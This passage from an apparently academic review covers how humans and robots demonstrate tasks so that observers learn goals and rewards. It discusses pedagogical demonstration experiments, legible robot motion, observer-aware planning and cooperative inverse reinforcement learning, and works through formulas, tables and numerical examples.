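The last formula comes from earlier models of how people teach a concept with examples. If a teacher illustrates "even number" by drawing three even numbers at random, with repeats allowed, 2, 2, 2 is as likely as 2, 18, 202. But a student who sees 2, 2, 2 will probably conclude that the concept is "the number 2". A good example has to fit the intended concept and fit the alternatives badly.

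The same reasoning applies to routes. Suppose two equally short routes lead to goal X, and someone heading for another goal, Y, is more likely to reach X by mistake along the first route than along the second. Ho and colleagues prove that a teacher will then prefer the second route. This preference depends on the observer allowing for mistakes, because if performers never made any, reaching X by either route would show that X was the goal.

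### The corridor and the cupboard

Suppose a person carries coffee to an office while a robot watches. The person can take the corridor or a detour past the supply cupboard. The robot thinks two goals are equally likely. The person may want the coffee delivered and the supplies checked, or only the coffee delivered. The person actually has the first goal. Someone with that goal who isn't thinking about the robot still takes the corridor on most mornings.

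| | Corridor | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Probability if the person also wants the supplies checked | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Probability if the person only wants the coffee delivered | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Robot's belief in the true goal afterwards | 0.45 | 0.91 |

The beliefs in the bottom row come from Bayes' rule. The robot's belief in the true goal is 0.80/(0.80 + 0.98), or 0.45, after the corridor and 0.20/(0.20 + 0.02), or 0.91, after the detour. The ordinary performance is therefore slightly misleading, since it lowers that belief from 0.50 to 0.45.

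An agent that is only doing the task takes the detour 20% of the time. According to the 2016 formula, a teacher takes it 67% of the time when α is 1 and 97% of the time when α is 5.

This formula ignores the detour's extra length. It can also give odd results when the teacher isn't trying very hard. If the person only wanted the coffee delivered, a teacher with α at 1 would take the detour 14% of the time, compared with 2% for someone just doing the task, even though the detour is longer and would mislead the robot about what the person wants.

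### Planning with the observer's belief as part of the state

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, replaced the choice between whole performances with a decision at every step. They treated showing as a Markov decision process in which the state has two parts, the state of the world s and the observer's current belief b. After each action the observer updates that belief:

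b′(R) ∝ P_do(a | s, R) × P(s′ | s, a) × b(R)

where ∝ means that the results are then rescaled to add up to one. (If the observer is also unsure how the world works, the middle term differs between the possibilities too.) The demonstrator's reward for the step is

R(s, a, s′) + κ [b′(R*) − b(R*)]

where R* is the true reward and κ is the value of taking the observer from complete disbelief to certainty. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, set out the full calculation for a demonstrator that looks ahead:

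Q(s, b, a) = sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × {R(s, a, s′) + κ [b′(R*) − b(R*)] + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, b′, a′)}

This objective has the same form as U = G − C + w × L, with κ as the weight w. L is the observer's learning progress, scored by its belief in the truth. Unlike correct reward shaping, adding this term changes the best way to perform the task, because the demonstrator keeps the credit for the observer's final belief when the task ends.

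In the coffee example, suppose the detour takes two extra steps and each step costs one point. The detour leaves the robot's belief 0.46 higher than the corridor would, so it is worthwhile if

κ × (0.909 − 0.449) > 2

which means that κ must be more than about 4.35. A person who thinks the robot's certainty is worth four steps should take the corridor, and one who thinks it is worth five should take the detour.

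A second detour teaches the robot less than the first. On a second morning, another detour would raise the robot's belief from 0.91 to 0.99, while the corridor would lower it to 0.89. The difference is only 0.10, so the detour is worthwhile only if κ is above about 20. A demonstrator with κ at 10 would therefore make the detour once and then go back to the corridor. A policy that depended only on the person's location couldn't do this, because the location is the same on both mornings.

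The threshold also depends on the learner model. If the robot assumed that people who only want coffee delivered wander past the cupboard 10% of the time, the detour would be weaker evidence, and κ would have to exceed 10 even on the first morning.

### What people do when they are showing

In their first experiment, Ho and colleagues recruited 60 people online to move around a small grid with three possible goals. Some participants just had to reach the goal and earned a bonus for each success. The others had to show a partner where the reward was, and their bonus depended on how well the partner did after watching.

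The clearest case was the goal in the upper right. Going right first looks like heading for the goal in the lower right, so going up first is more informative. Across the two goals for which the model predicted a difference, people showing the task took the more informative route in an average of 1.82 of three rounds, compared with 1.05 for people just doing it. The partner could see where each route ended, so the choice of route probably didn't affect the partner's score. The more informative route would help an observer who had to guess the goal early, which is the aim of research on legible robot motion.

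The second experiment gave demonstrators more to teach. Participants crossed a grid of coloured tiles to reach a goal worth 10 points. White tiles were always safe. Orange, purple and blue tiles could each be safe or make the participant lose two points, giving eight combinations. Everyone practised finding out which colours were safe, and then crossed the grid once for each combination after being told which were safe. Of the 58 people analysed, 29 only had to do the task. The other 29 were also told that someone would watch them and then use what they had learned on a different grid, and that the observer's points would be added to the participant's bonus.

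| Average | Doing | Showing |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of coloured tiles visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of visits on coloured tiles, after reaching the first one | 82% | 87% |
| Number of returns to a tile already visited | 0.10 | 1.38 |

People who were only doing the task took efficient routes. Those who were showing it wandered through several safe colours, stayed on safe coloured tiles when they could have used white ones, and went back and forth across the boundary between two safe colours. An observer learns nothing from a step on a white tile, since white is always safe, but repeatedly choosing to step on purple is good evidence that purple is safe too.

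The two groups earned about the same number of points because the task didn't penalize extra steps. So the experiment shows that people will take extra steps to teach, but not that they will give up points to do so.

The payment was a kind of learning-speed reward, since it depended on what another person could do after a single lesson. But the demonstrators who received it also knew that somebody would be learning from them, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of having a student. The demonstrators got no feedback about their partners' results, so they couldn't have learned how to teach from the reward and must have relied on a learner model they already had.

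### Did observers learn more?

Ho and colleagues first gave the recorded routes to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which finds the feature weights that make the observed behaviour most probable. The weights it learned from showing were closer to the true ones than those from doing, both with people's routes and with routes generated by the models. The researchers chart this improvement but don't report a statistical test of it, so it is evidence that ordinary algorithms can benefit from teaching, but it doesn't reliably show how large the benefit is.

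In 2018, Ho and colleagues showed all 464 recorded crossings to new participants. Each participant watched one crossing, judged whether each of the three colours was safe, and gained or lost five cents per answer. The odds of a correct answer were about 1.5 times higher when the demonstrator had been showing the task rather than just doing it. An observer who would otherwise be right 75% of the time would be right about 82% of the time. Telling observers that the demonstrator was trying to teach them raised the odds by a factor of only 1.14.

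### Does the model explain the behaviour?

The machine-learning conference NIPS published its reviewers' comments on the original draft. NIPS's reviews of *Showing versus Doing* (2016) include several doubts about how well the model fitted the data:

- One reviewer thought the charts might exaggerate the fit because they showed only the model's two most probable routes. Swerving routes may have had a higher total probability than the straight ones on display.
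- The model needed an extra preference for short routes to match the second experiment.
- The model gave most of the observed routes very low probabilities, and one reviewer calculated that the overall difference between showing and doing was only about 0.02.
- People who are showing might simply act more randomly. That alone would increase the variety of tiles they visit.

The published paper deals with the last point best. Ho and colleagues set the plain model's randomness to whatever fitted the data best, and the teaching model still fitted the showing group better. The plain model fitted the doing group better with one adjustable number against the teaching model's four, so flexibility alone doesn't explain the teaching model's better fit to the showing group.

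In the first experiment, the model also wrongly predicted no difference between the groups on the way to the lower right goal, where people who were showing often swerved. Ho and colleagues suggest that people may have swerved to signal that they were heading directly for that goal, but this is an explanation after the fact. In the second experiment, the researchers fitted the model separately to each combination of colours. The best value of α for the showing group was 1 for five combinations, and 5, 10 and 20 for the other three. There is no obvious reason why people should try so much harder to teach when a different colour is safe.

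The later model did better on the same data. In 2018, adding the observer's belief significantly improved the fit for seven of the eight combinations in the showing group and for only one in the doing group. Fitting the model to each person in the 2020 analysis gave a similar result. The estimated weight on the observer's belief averaged 5.3 points for people who were showing, so full certainty was worth a little more to them than avoiding two dangerous tiles.

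That estimate is rough, because people who were only doing the task averaged 2.6 points even though they had no student. People also differed a lot. Adding the observer's belief improved the likelihood-ratio statistic by an average of 13.5 in the showing group and 3.5 in the doing group, with standard deviations of 8.8 and 4.6. Some people told about the observer probably just did the task. These three papers all analyse the same 58 people, so their agreement is weaker support than three separate experiments would be.

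### Taking a risk in order to teach

*Communication in Action* also reports a new experiment in which teaching could lose participants points. The 80 participants had to reach a goal worth 50 points, and they lost one point for each step and ten for each red tile. Green "jumper" tiles sometimes carried them two tiles instead of one. Strong jumpers did this three quarters of the time and weak ones a quarter of the time. All participants knew which kind they had. The 41 people in the showing group also knew that a partner would watch them and try to identify the kind of jumper, and that the partner's answer would win or lose them 50 points.

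A demonstrator can teach this either by jumping many times in safe places, so that the observer can count how often the jumps succeed, or by trying to jump over a red tile. With strong jumpers, such an attempt lands on red a quarter of the time and loses 2.5 points on average, compared with 7.5 points with weak ones. An observer who sees the demonstrator take this risk can infer that it expects the jump to work, even if the jump fails.

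The second method is useful only if the observer thinks about why the demonstrator acted. Ho and colleagues therefore simulated one teacher that planned for an observer who infers intentions and another that planned for an observer who only counts outcomes. Both jumped more than an agent simply doing the task, but only the first took more risky jumps.

People behaved like the first kind. Those showing the task made about 0.7 more jumps per round than those doing it, and the odds that any given jump was risky were about 2.7 times as high. This is the best evidence in the series that people plan for an observer who interprets their actions, because random behaviour or simple repetition wouldn't favour risky jumps. People also risked a loss on the task in order to teach, as the model predicts when certainty is valuable enough.

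When 320 new participants watched these rounds, their odds of identifying the jumpers correctly more than doubled if the demonstrator had been showing. The modelling result was less clear-cut than in the coloured-tile task, because adding the observer's belief significantly improved the model's fit even for people who were only doing the task, although the improvement was much larger for those who were showing.

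### Which students do people find easy to teach?

A demonstrator who assumes that the student infers intentions will teach badly if the student learns in another way. To find out how people expect students to learn, Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, had participants teach several kinds of artificial student and compared which kinds they taught best. The participants used rewards and punishments instead of demonstrations, and had to teach as fast as possible.

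The student was a cartoon dog on a row of four tiles, with its home at the right-hand end. The dog had to learn to walk home from every tile, but it always started on the tile next to the door. A teacher who rewarded it for going straight home could never teach it about the other tiles. The best method was to first get the dog to walk away from home, by punishing moves to the right or rewarding moves to the left, and then reverse the rewards and punishments once it reached the far end.

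Most of the dogs used Q-learning, a standard method in which the student keeps an estimate of how good each action is in each place. After a reward r, it updates the estimate for the action it has just taken:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − η) Q(s, a) + η [r + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)]

where η is the step size and γ is the discount factor. A dog with γ at zero considers only the reward for the move itself. A dog with γ at 0.9 also gives the move credit for the place it leads to. Another kind of dog, the action-signalling learner, treated each reward as a message about whether the move was correct and ignored what came next.

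Chuang and colleagues analysed 915 training sessions by 305 people. A session counted as a failure if the dog hadn't learned the whole task within 40 steps.

| Student | Sessions in which people succeeded |
|---|---|
| Q-learner, γ = 0 | 56% |
| Q-learner, γ = 0.1 | 51% |
| Q-learner, γ = 0.45 | 42% |
| Q-learner, γ = 0.9 | 28% |
| Action-signalling learner | 35% |

When people succeeded, they took 17 to 19 steps on average with every kind of dog. The optimal teacher always succeeded, in an average of 11 steps. Chuang and colleagues proved that this teacher would be equally fast with all five dogs, because it can always choose a reward that changes the dog's order of preference in the same way. They conclude that the differences in the table come from people's assumptions, and that people expect a student to be short-sighted.

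A student that gives weight to future rewards can learn the opposite of what its teacher intends. Suppose the teacher's earlier praise has made the best action on a tile worth 0.5 to the dog, and the teacher now punishes the dog with −0.3 for moving there. With γ at zero, the dog learns that the move was bad. With γ at 0.9, it adds 0.9 × 0.5 to the punishment and gets +0.15, so it learns that the move was good.

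The gap may have other explanations. The proof allows rewards of any size, but participants' slider went only from −1 to 1, so some early mistakes may have been harder to undo with a long-sighted dog. Participants could also see the dog's current preferences, and how their feedback would change them, before they gave it, so much of the difficulty may have been in planning several steps ahead. In Chuang, Zhang and colleagues' earlier version (2020), which recruited 791 people, seeing these effects in real time helped only weakly.

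The result for the action-signalling dog seems to contradict a 2019 experiment by Ho and others, in which people taught this kind of student much more easily than a Q-learner. Chuang and colleagues suggest that their task was unusually hard for this student, because once the dog is nearly certain about an action, the teacher has trouble reversing the lesson. But the earlier experiment tried only one setting of the Q-learner, and some of its analyses suggested that people might manage to teach a more short-sighted one. In the 2021 experiment, the action-signalling dog also did slightly better than the most long-sighted Q-learner, though not significantly so in statistical terms. The two studies may therefore disagree less than they appear to, since in both, people had the most trouble with a student that gave an action credit for what might come later.

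## Behaviour that makes a goal clear early

A student who watches a whole demonstration can see where it ended, but someone working beside a robot often needs to know the robot's goal before it finishes moving. If they are clearing a table together and the robot reaches for one of the last two objects, the person wants to know which one in time to pick up the other.

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguished two properties that are easy to confuse. Motion is legible if it lets an observer infer the goal quickly and confidently. It is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare this with handwriting, which people make clear when somebody else has to read it, although such careful writing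 would be unexpected in a diary.

A straight reach towards an object is predictable, but if another object is close by, the reach could be aimed at either one for much of the way. A reach that bends away from the wrong object is less predictable but shows the goal sooner.

### Scoring early understanding

Let b(t) be the observer's belief in the true goal at moment t, and T the length of the movement. The legibility score is a weighted average of these beliefs:

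legibility = [sum over t of f(t) × b(t)] / [sum over t of f(t)]

The usual weight is f(t) = T − t, so early moments count most. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) still uses the score with these weights.

Suppose a movement has four moments, with weights 4, 3, 2 and 1.

| Moment | Weight | Belief, direct path | Belief, curved path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
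| 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Legibility | | 0.56 | 0.755 |

For the direct path, the weighted beliefs add up to 2 + 1.5 + 1.2 + 0.9 = 5.6, and dividing by the total weight of 10 gives a score of 0.56. Both paths leave the observer nearly certain by the end, but the curved path scores higher because the observer reaches that certainty sooner. Raising the belief by 0.1 adds 0.04 to the score at the first moment but only 0.01 at the last.

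Legibility is a learning-speed reward for a student with only one thing to learn, the demonstrator's goal. The student's belief in that goal is its test score, and legibility is the area under its learning curve, with extra weight on the early part. The demonstrator calculates the beliefs from a learner model, so it doesn't have to test anyone.

In that model, the observer expects efficient behaviour and compares how well each goal explains the movement so far. If S is the starting point, Q the current position and V_G(x) the lowest cost of reaching goal G from x, the observer's belief is

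b(G) ∝ P(G) × exp[V_G(S) − V_G(Q)]

where P(G) is the belief beforehand. The cost of the path already travelled drops out because it is the same for every goal. What matters is how much closer the robot has come to each one.

For example, a robot waiter has to cross a room to one of two tables, which are 4 metres apart and each 10 metres away. Cost is distance, and the observer initially considers both tables equally likely. If the robot heads straight for the right-hand table, after 2.6 metres it is 7.4 metres from that table and 7.7 from the other, and the observer's belief that it is going to the right-hand table is only 0.57. If it veers sharply to the right instead, after 2.6 metres it is 8.5 metres from the right-hand table and 9.5 from the left-hand one, and the belief is 0.73. The whole trip is then 11.1 metres instead of 10.

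### Why exaggeration needs a limit

A program that searches for the most legible path ends up exaggerating without being told to, like the demonstrator with the strength dial. How much it exaggerates depends on the scene. The path curves more widely when the goals are close together. For the middle of three goals, a straight path can be the most legible, because a curve to either side would suggest one of the other goals.

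The search can also bend the path much too far. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) measures cost by squared speed. With this cost and two goals, moving further from the wrong goal always makes that goal look less likely. The modelled belief in the true goal approaches 1 but never reaches it, so a wider curve always scores slightly higher and the path keeps bending outwards without limit.

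A real observer would at some point stop comparing the two goals and decide that the robot had broken down or was going somewhere else. The model has no place for that thought, because its list contains only the two goals. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limited the search to paths with

C(path) ≤ β

where C is the cost and β the most that the designer will allow. Once the path reaches this limit, the search in effect improves legibility − λC, where λ is the price on cost that keeps the path within the limit. This is the trade-off in U = G − C + w × L again, with w equal to 1/λ. The limit keeps the robot away from paths for which the learner model is wrong, but it doesn't correct the model.

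The same problem appears when the agent plans a series of actions rather than a curve. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, generated up to 200 plans for each problem in nine standard planning tasks and picked the one with the highest legibility after subtracting a penalty for length. The table compares the chosen plan with the shortest one in three of the tasks, for an observer who sees every action. A legibility of 2 means the plan is twice as legible as the shortest one.

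| Task | No penalty | Penalty of 0.01 per step | Penalty of 0.1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics: legibility | 3.08 | 1.43 | 1.06 |
| Logistics: length | 3.21 | 1.17 | 1.01 |
| Stacking blocks: legibility | 2.44 | 1.24 | 1.00 |
| Stacking blocks: length | 6.24 | 2.54 | 1.00 |
| Kitchen: legibility | 1.43 | 1.16 | 1.00 |
| Kitchen: length | 1.26 | 1.11 | 1.00 |

Without a penalty, some agents repeated loops of actions that kept raising the score, and their plans grew to three to six times the necessary length. In logistics, plans made with a small penalty kept a useful part of the gain and took 17% more steps. No single penalty suits every task. In a grid-navigation task, the best plan was 35% longer than the shortest but only 3% more legible.

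### The early tests with people

Dragan and her colleagues tested these ideas on people in two studies, both published in 2013. In the first, 432 people recruited online watched videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reaching for one of two neighbouring objects. Some stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal, with earlier correct answers scoring higher. They averaged 6.75 with the legible movement and 5.73 with the predictable one. Guessing at random moments would have scored 2.5. The difference between the two movements was statistically significant but small, explaining about 2% of the variation in scores. It was also smaller for the human than for the dot and the robot.

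The other participants rated how well each movement matched what they had expected. The predictable path scored higher for the dot and the human but not for HERB. When the researchers asked five new people how they expected HERB to reach, they got five different answers. One thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another thought it would move one joint at a time. So the learner model was wrong about HERB, and no single correction would have made it right for everyone.

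The second study varied the limit β. It used seven paths of a dot, from the direct path to a very wide curve with a limit of 320, and 297 people gave usable answers. Every path with a limit of 20 or more was clearly more legible than the direct one. Average legibility peaked at a limit of 40, and this time the choice of path explained about 20% of the variation.

The researchers had predicted that legibility would fall beyond some limit, but it didn't fall significantly. With the widest curve, most people either answered almost at once or waited until the end, which suggested that the middle of the path was confusing. A follow-up with 90 people therefore showed only the first half of three of the paths. Confidence and accuracy were highest with the limit of 40. People who saw the widest curve were more inclined to believe that the dot was heading for neither goal. A demonstrator rewarded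 by the original formula would have kept widening its curve after this stopped helping observers, and it could have learned where to stop only from their answers.

### Planning that includes an observer

Miura and Zilberstein (2021), in *A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity*, extended the idea from paths to any task made up of decisions. They start with a Markov decision process and add a list of types the agent might be. They also add a rule that turns everything the observer has seen into a belief about the agent's type. The agent's reward can then depend on this belief as well as on what happens in the task. The method Ho and colleagues used to model demonstrators fits the same pattern.

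A type can be a goal. In one example, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell either ARMS or RAMS. Taking the S off the stack is an efficient first move towards either word, so it doesn't show which one the agent wants. A legible agent that wants ARMS first puts the R on the A, which would be wasteful if it wanted RAMS.

A type can also be a state of knowledge or an ability. A self-driving car that has noticed a pedestrian shows this by braking long before it has to, because a car that hadn't noticed would keep its speed. To show that it can handle an awkwardly shaped block, an agent picks the block up and puts it down again. If the agent is rewarded only for what the observer believes, it may keep repeating this.

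Another remedy for such behaviour, from Miura and Zilberstein, is to add an agent that acts at random to the observer's list of types, and to penalise behaviour that makes this type look likely. In a maze where the legible agent made a detour to rule out the wrong goal, this shortened the detour. The observer in the model can then think that the agent isn't pursuing any of the goals, as the volunteers in the dot experiment evidently did.

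This kind of planning takes a lot of computation. The agent must consider every history the observer might have seen, and Miura and Zilberstein proved that the general problem with a Bayesian observer is PSPACE-complete, a class for which no efficient general algorithm is known. Their exact method failed to solve some of the small examples within an hour. An approximate search based on random trial runs improved on ordinary behaviour in every problem but one, where ordinary behaviour was already best. Miura, Buffet and Zilberstein later reduced the computation by dividing the observer's possible beliefs into a grid (*Approximation Algorithms for Observer Aware MDPs*, 2024).

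### Leaders and followers

In a team, the observer can act on what it infers about the goal. *Active Legibility in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Pan et al., 2024) begins with a leader and a follower who have to meet at one of several exits. Only the leader knows which one. If it takes the shortest route, the follower can't tell two exits apart for the first five steps and has to trail behind, and the pair need 18 moves in total. If the leader takes a longer route that rules out the wrong exit, the follower can take a shortcut, and they need 16.

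To train such a leader, Liu and colleagues add a bonus to its ordinary reward r after each action:

r + w × [D(before) − D(after)]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the observer's belief is from certainty about the true goal. (As printed, the formula makes D infinite whenever the observer has any doubt, so a working version needs either the two distributions in the opposite order or some smoothing.) In the opposite order, D is simply −log b, where b is the belief in the true goal, and the bonus becomes

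w × log[b(after) / b(before)]

Raising the belief from 0.25 to 0.5 is then worth as much as raising it from 0.5 to 1. This is learning progress on a logarithmic scale, so without discounting it doesn't reward speed. The leader benefits from being clear early because later rewards are discounted and because the team saves moves.

Liu and colleagues ran their main test in a maze of 10 by 16 squares with four exits. The agents earned a reward for finishing together and received a small penalty for each move. The researchers compared their method with independent Q-learning, in which each agent learns alone, and with four methods designed for training teams.

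| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Q-learning with the legibility bonus | 0.89 |
| Independent Q-learning | 0.54 |
| VDN | 0.49 |
| MADDPG | 0.00 |
| QMIX | −0.09 |
| DQN with the legibility bonus | −0.11 |
| SARSA with the legibility bonus | −0.19 |
| MAVEN | −0.22 |

The score of 0.89 came with w at 0.01. At 0.1, the team did much worse, although the follower guessed the exit more accurately than ever. The leader apparently made its goal clear at the expense of finishing the task.

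The lead over independent Q-learning overstates the bonus's effect, because the new method also gave the follower a way to infer the leader's goal. Without the bonus (w = 0), the follower guessed the goal correctly in fewer than 70% of episodes and needed nearly half of the episode to do so. As the weight w increased, accuracy approached 100% and the time fell to about a quarter of the episode. The bonus had a smaller effect on finishing the task in the two cases where Liu and colleagues report it. It raised the success rate from 15% to 20% with SARSA and by about ten percentage points with DQN, but a larger weight lowered the rate again in both cases.

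A second environment had three agents and six landmarks. The leader knew the target, the second agent could see only the leader, and the third could see only the second. The best method with the bonus scored −1.39, compared with −1.88 for the best standard method, but another version with the bonus also scored −1.88. Liu and colleagues designed both environments to make recognising goals important, and they acknowledge they don't know how well the method would work elsewhere.

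*Teammates, Am I Clear?* (Faria, Melo and Paiva, 2025) makes a cleaner comparison by changing only the leader. The follower always inferred the leader's next goal with Bayes' rule and then acted efficiently. One leader maximised the task reward, and the other maximised the probability that an observer would assign to the true goal after seeing the leader's current action.

In a foraging game, both agents had to stand at an item to collect it, and only the leader knew the order of the six items. Over about 250 games per grid size, teams with a legible leader finished significantly sooner on five of the seven sizes. On the other two, they were about one step faster (38 steps against 39, and 54 against 55), which could be chance. Followers of a legible leader identified each item up to one step sooner on grids up to 8 by 8, and 8 to 17 steps sooner on larger grids, probably because a leader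 with more room has more ways to make its goal obvious.

The result was different when the goals could run away. Two hunters had to catch seven prey in a set order, and the prey kept as far from the hunters as they could.

| Grid | Steps to catch all prey, efficient leader | Steps to catch all prey, legible leader | Did the follower identify the next prey sooner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 by 10 | 113 | 90 | Yes |
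| 15 by 15 | about 135 | about 135 | Yes |
| 20 by 20 | about 315 | about 315 | No |

On the middle grid, the follower identified the target sooner, but the team was no faster. Faria and colleagues suggest that a leader going straight for its target gives the prey less time to cluster, and that on large grids this advantage cancels the benefit of being clear. They propose a leader that signals while the prey are spread out and hunts efficiently once the prey begin to cluster. Their legible leader couldn't make that switch because it was rewarded only for clarity, with no separate reward for catching prey quickly.

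### Knowing the goal without knowing how to reach it

In the team experiments, the follower learned through its own training how to reach an exit or catch prey, and it watched the leader only to find out which target to go for. A student learning a skill often has the opposite problem. The coffee robot knows that the person wants coffee, but it has to learn how to make the coffee, what to do when the jar is empty and what to keep away from.

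When the observer already knows the goal, legibility is useless as a reward for teaching. The observer's belief in the true goal is 1 from the start, so every performance gets the top score. The demonstrator would earn no extra reward for opening the cupboard to show the robot the spare supplies.

A legible path can also teach the wrong lesson. Dragan and Srinivasa gave their program a scene with an obstacle and a penalty for coming too close to it. The most predictable path kept well clear. The legible path passed much closer to the obstacle than an observer would expect, because that side was the one away from the wrong goal. The risk makes the goal on that side more convincing, but a student who copied the path would learn to pass close to obstacles, and one who inferred the reward behind it might conclude that getting close to them doesn't matter much.

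Suppose the obstacle is the hot plate and the robot is learning to reach for a jar. The close path has a legibility of 0.755 and the wide one 0.56, as in the example with four moments. A student who copies the close path touches the hot plate on three mornings in ten, while one who copies the wide path does so on one in fifty. If fetching the jar is worth one point and touching the hot plate loses five, the students average

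close path: 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.5

wide path: 1 − 0.02 × 5 = 0.9

A demonstrator rewarded for legibility will choose the close path. It will choose the wide path if it is instead rewarded for the student's own task return, measured when the student works alone with the jars in new places. Moving the jars matters because a student who had learned only "the right-hand jar" would pass a test that kept them in the same places.

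The observer's list of possibilities can contain sets of preferences, such as "wants the right-hand jar and avoids the hot plate", instead of goals alone. A reward based on the observer's beliefs then covers what to avoid as well as where to go, as it did when Ho and colleagues' demonstrators showed which tiles were safe. But an observer can know that the hot plate is dangerous and still be unable to steer an arm around it. For the demonstrator to teach that part of the skill, its reward has to depend on what the observer can do.

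### Observers with different views and different beliefs

A movement that is legible to one person may not be to another. A swerve that is obvious from the side can be nearly invisible to someone looking along it, and an observer behind a wall sees only part of the path. *Legibot* (2024), a method for robots that deliver things to people, therefore represents each observer by their position and the direction they are facing.

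Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, give each observer a separate score, based only on the part of the path that this observer can see. For cooperative observers, the robot maximises

sum over o of M(o) × legibility(part of the path that o sees)

where M(o) is the importance of observer o. The weights on time restart for each observer, so the robot has to be clear soon after it comes into that person's view. An observer who sees nothing counts as having no belief in the true goal. The robot therefore has a reason to go where people can see it, even if that takes longer.

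A weighted sum, like an average over students, can be high even when someone doesn't understand, so a designer who needs everyone to understand should base the reward on the lowest score instead. Liu and colleagues also use a weighted combination, and suggest giving more weight to the teammates whose cooperation helps most.

Observers may also start with different expectations. Suppose one gives the true goal a probability of 0.5, and another, who has seen the robot go elsewhere all week, gives it 0.1. A mild curve in the robot's path that is four times as likely under the true goal as under the alternative raises these beliefs to 0.80 and 0.31. A stronger curve that is twenty times as likely raises them to 0.95 and 0.69, which is 0.15 higher for the first observer and 0.38 higher for the second. A demonstrator that assumed everyone began at even odds would have little reason to use the stronger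 curve, and the mild one would leave the second observer favouring the wrong goal.

Finally, the observer may have a different picture of the task from the demonstrator's. Persiani and Hellström describe a robot that searches for people in a dangerous building while a commander outside follows it on a map. The robot has detected obstacles that the map doesn't show, so it has to consider both how hard each route actually is to cross and how the route would look to someone who believes the floor is clear. In their example, the legible route goes over some of the obstacles, because the easier route would look to the commander like a trip to another room. This lets the commander work out the robot's destination sooner, but doesn't reveal the obstacles.

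## Shared rewards and students who know they are being taught

A demonstrator that shares in its student's later rewards has a reason to teach even without a bonus for learning speed. Teaching arises this way in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Efficient learning is a by-product of the game rather than the objective, as it is in machine teaching.

### A game with one secret

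The two players are a human and a robot acting in the same world. The game works like a Markov decision process, but the reward also depends on θ, a set of numbers describing what the human wants. The human knows θ from the start, while the robot knows only how likely each value is. At every step both players see the state, act, see what the other did, and receive the same reward:

R(state, human's action, robot's action; θ)

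The robot tries to maximize the human's reward but doesn't adopt the human's tastes. It should learn that the person wants coffee without coming to want coffee for itself.

To study demonstrations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues split the game into two phases. In the learning phase the players take turns acting, and in the deployment phase the robot acts alone. Any benefit from a lesson therefore comes in the deployment phase.

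Finding the best pair of policies for two agents who know different things is normally extremely hard, but it is easier here because θ is the only private information. The problem can be recast as one faced by a coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not θ. Before each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule that assigns an action to each possible θ. This is a single-agent problem with a partly hidden state, known as a partially observable Markov decision process. The number of hidden states is the number of world states times the number of possible values of θ, so 100 locations and 8 possible sets of preferences make 800.

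So the best policies need only the current state and the robot's belief about θ, not the rest of the history. Even so, with four possible moves and eight values of θ, the coordinator has 4⁸ = 65,536 rules to choose from for the human at each step. The solution also assumes that the players can agree on their policies in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call infeasible in reality.

### Why an expert can choose the wrong lesson

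They use a small example to prove that an expert's performance isn't always the best demonstration. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ ranges from 0 to 1. The human first makes two items, in any combination. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

An expert makes two of whichever item is worth more, and makes one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5. A robot that expects this and sees two staples concludes that θ is below 0.5, and makes 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each. If θ is really 0.49, the expert makes two staples and the robot therefore makes 90.

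| Human makes | Value | Robot then makes | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

The human gives up 0.02 on its own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. Starting with two staples leads to a total of 92(1 − θ), while starting with one of each always leads to 51, so one of each is better than two staples when θ is above 41/92. By the same argument, it is better than two paperclips when θ is below 51/92. One of each is therefore the best start for θ between about 0.45 and 0.55, whereas the expert would make one of each at only a single value of θ.

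The robot's best response does not change once it accounts for what the human is doing. Choosing one of each now means that θ is near 0.5, so 50 of each is still the best response.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then tried larger problems, in which the human steered a robot around a grid for half the available time and the robot then started alone from a random place. The rewards were made up of 3 or 10 overlapping features with random weights. The robot used a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm that looks for a reward under which the expected features match the ones it saw. An expert demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned where that spot was and little else. An instructive demonstrator chose the path with the highest value of

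reward along the path − η × (difference between the path's features and those the robot would expect under the true θ)²

In the paper's illustration, this path visited both areas with high rewards. Across 500 random rewards for each number of features, the instructive demonstrator did better on all three measures: the reward the robot lost through its errors and two measures of how far its estimate was from the truth. Every F statistic was above 962, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, though the statistic doesn't measure its size. On the two measures of the estimate, the advantage was larger with 3 features than with 10.

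The robot learned most when it expected the human to act well but not perfectly. If it expected random behaviour, it learned nothing from the demonstration. If it expected perfection, many different rewards would have led to the same path, so the human could not show it which one was correct.

The weight η sets how much information counts, much like w in the general formula. The researchers chose it by cross-validation. They used the difference in features as a stand-in for the reward the robot would later lose, which takes a lot of computation to calculate. The working algorithm therefore includes an explicit bonus for teaching, which the theory does not have.

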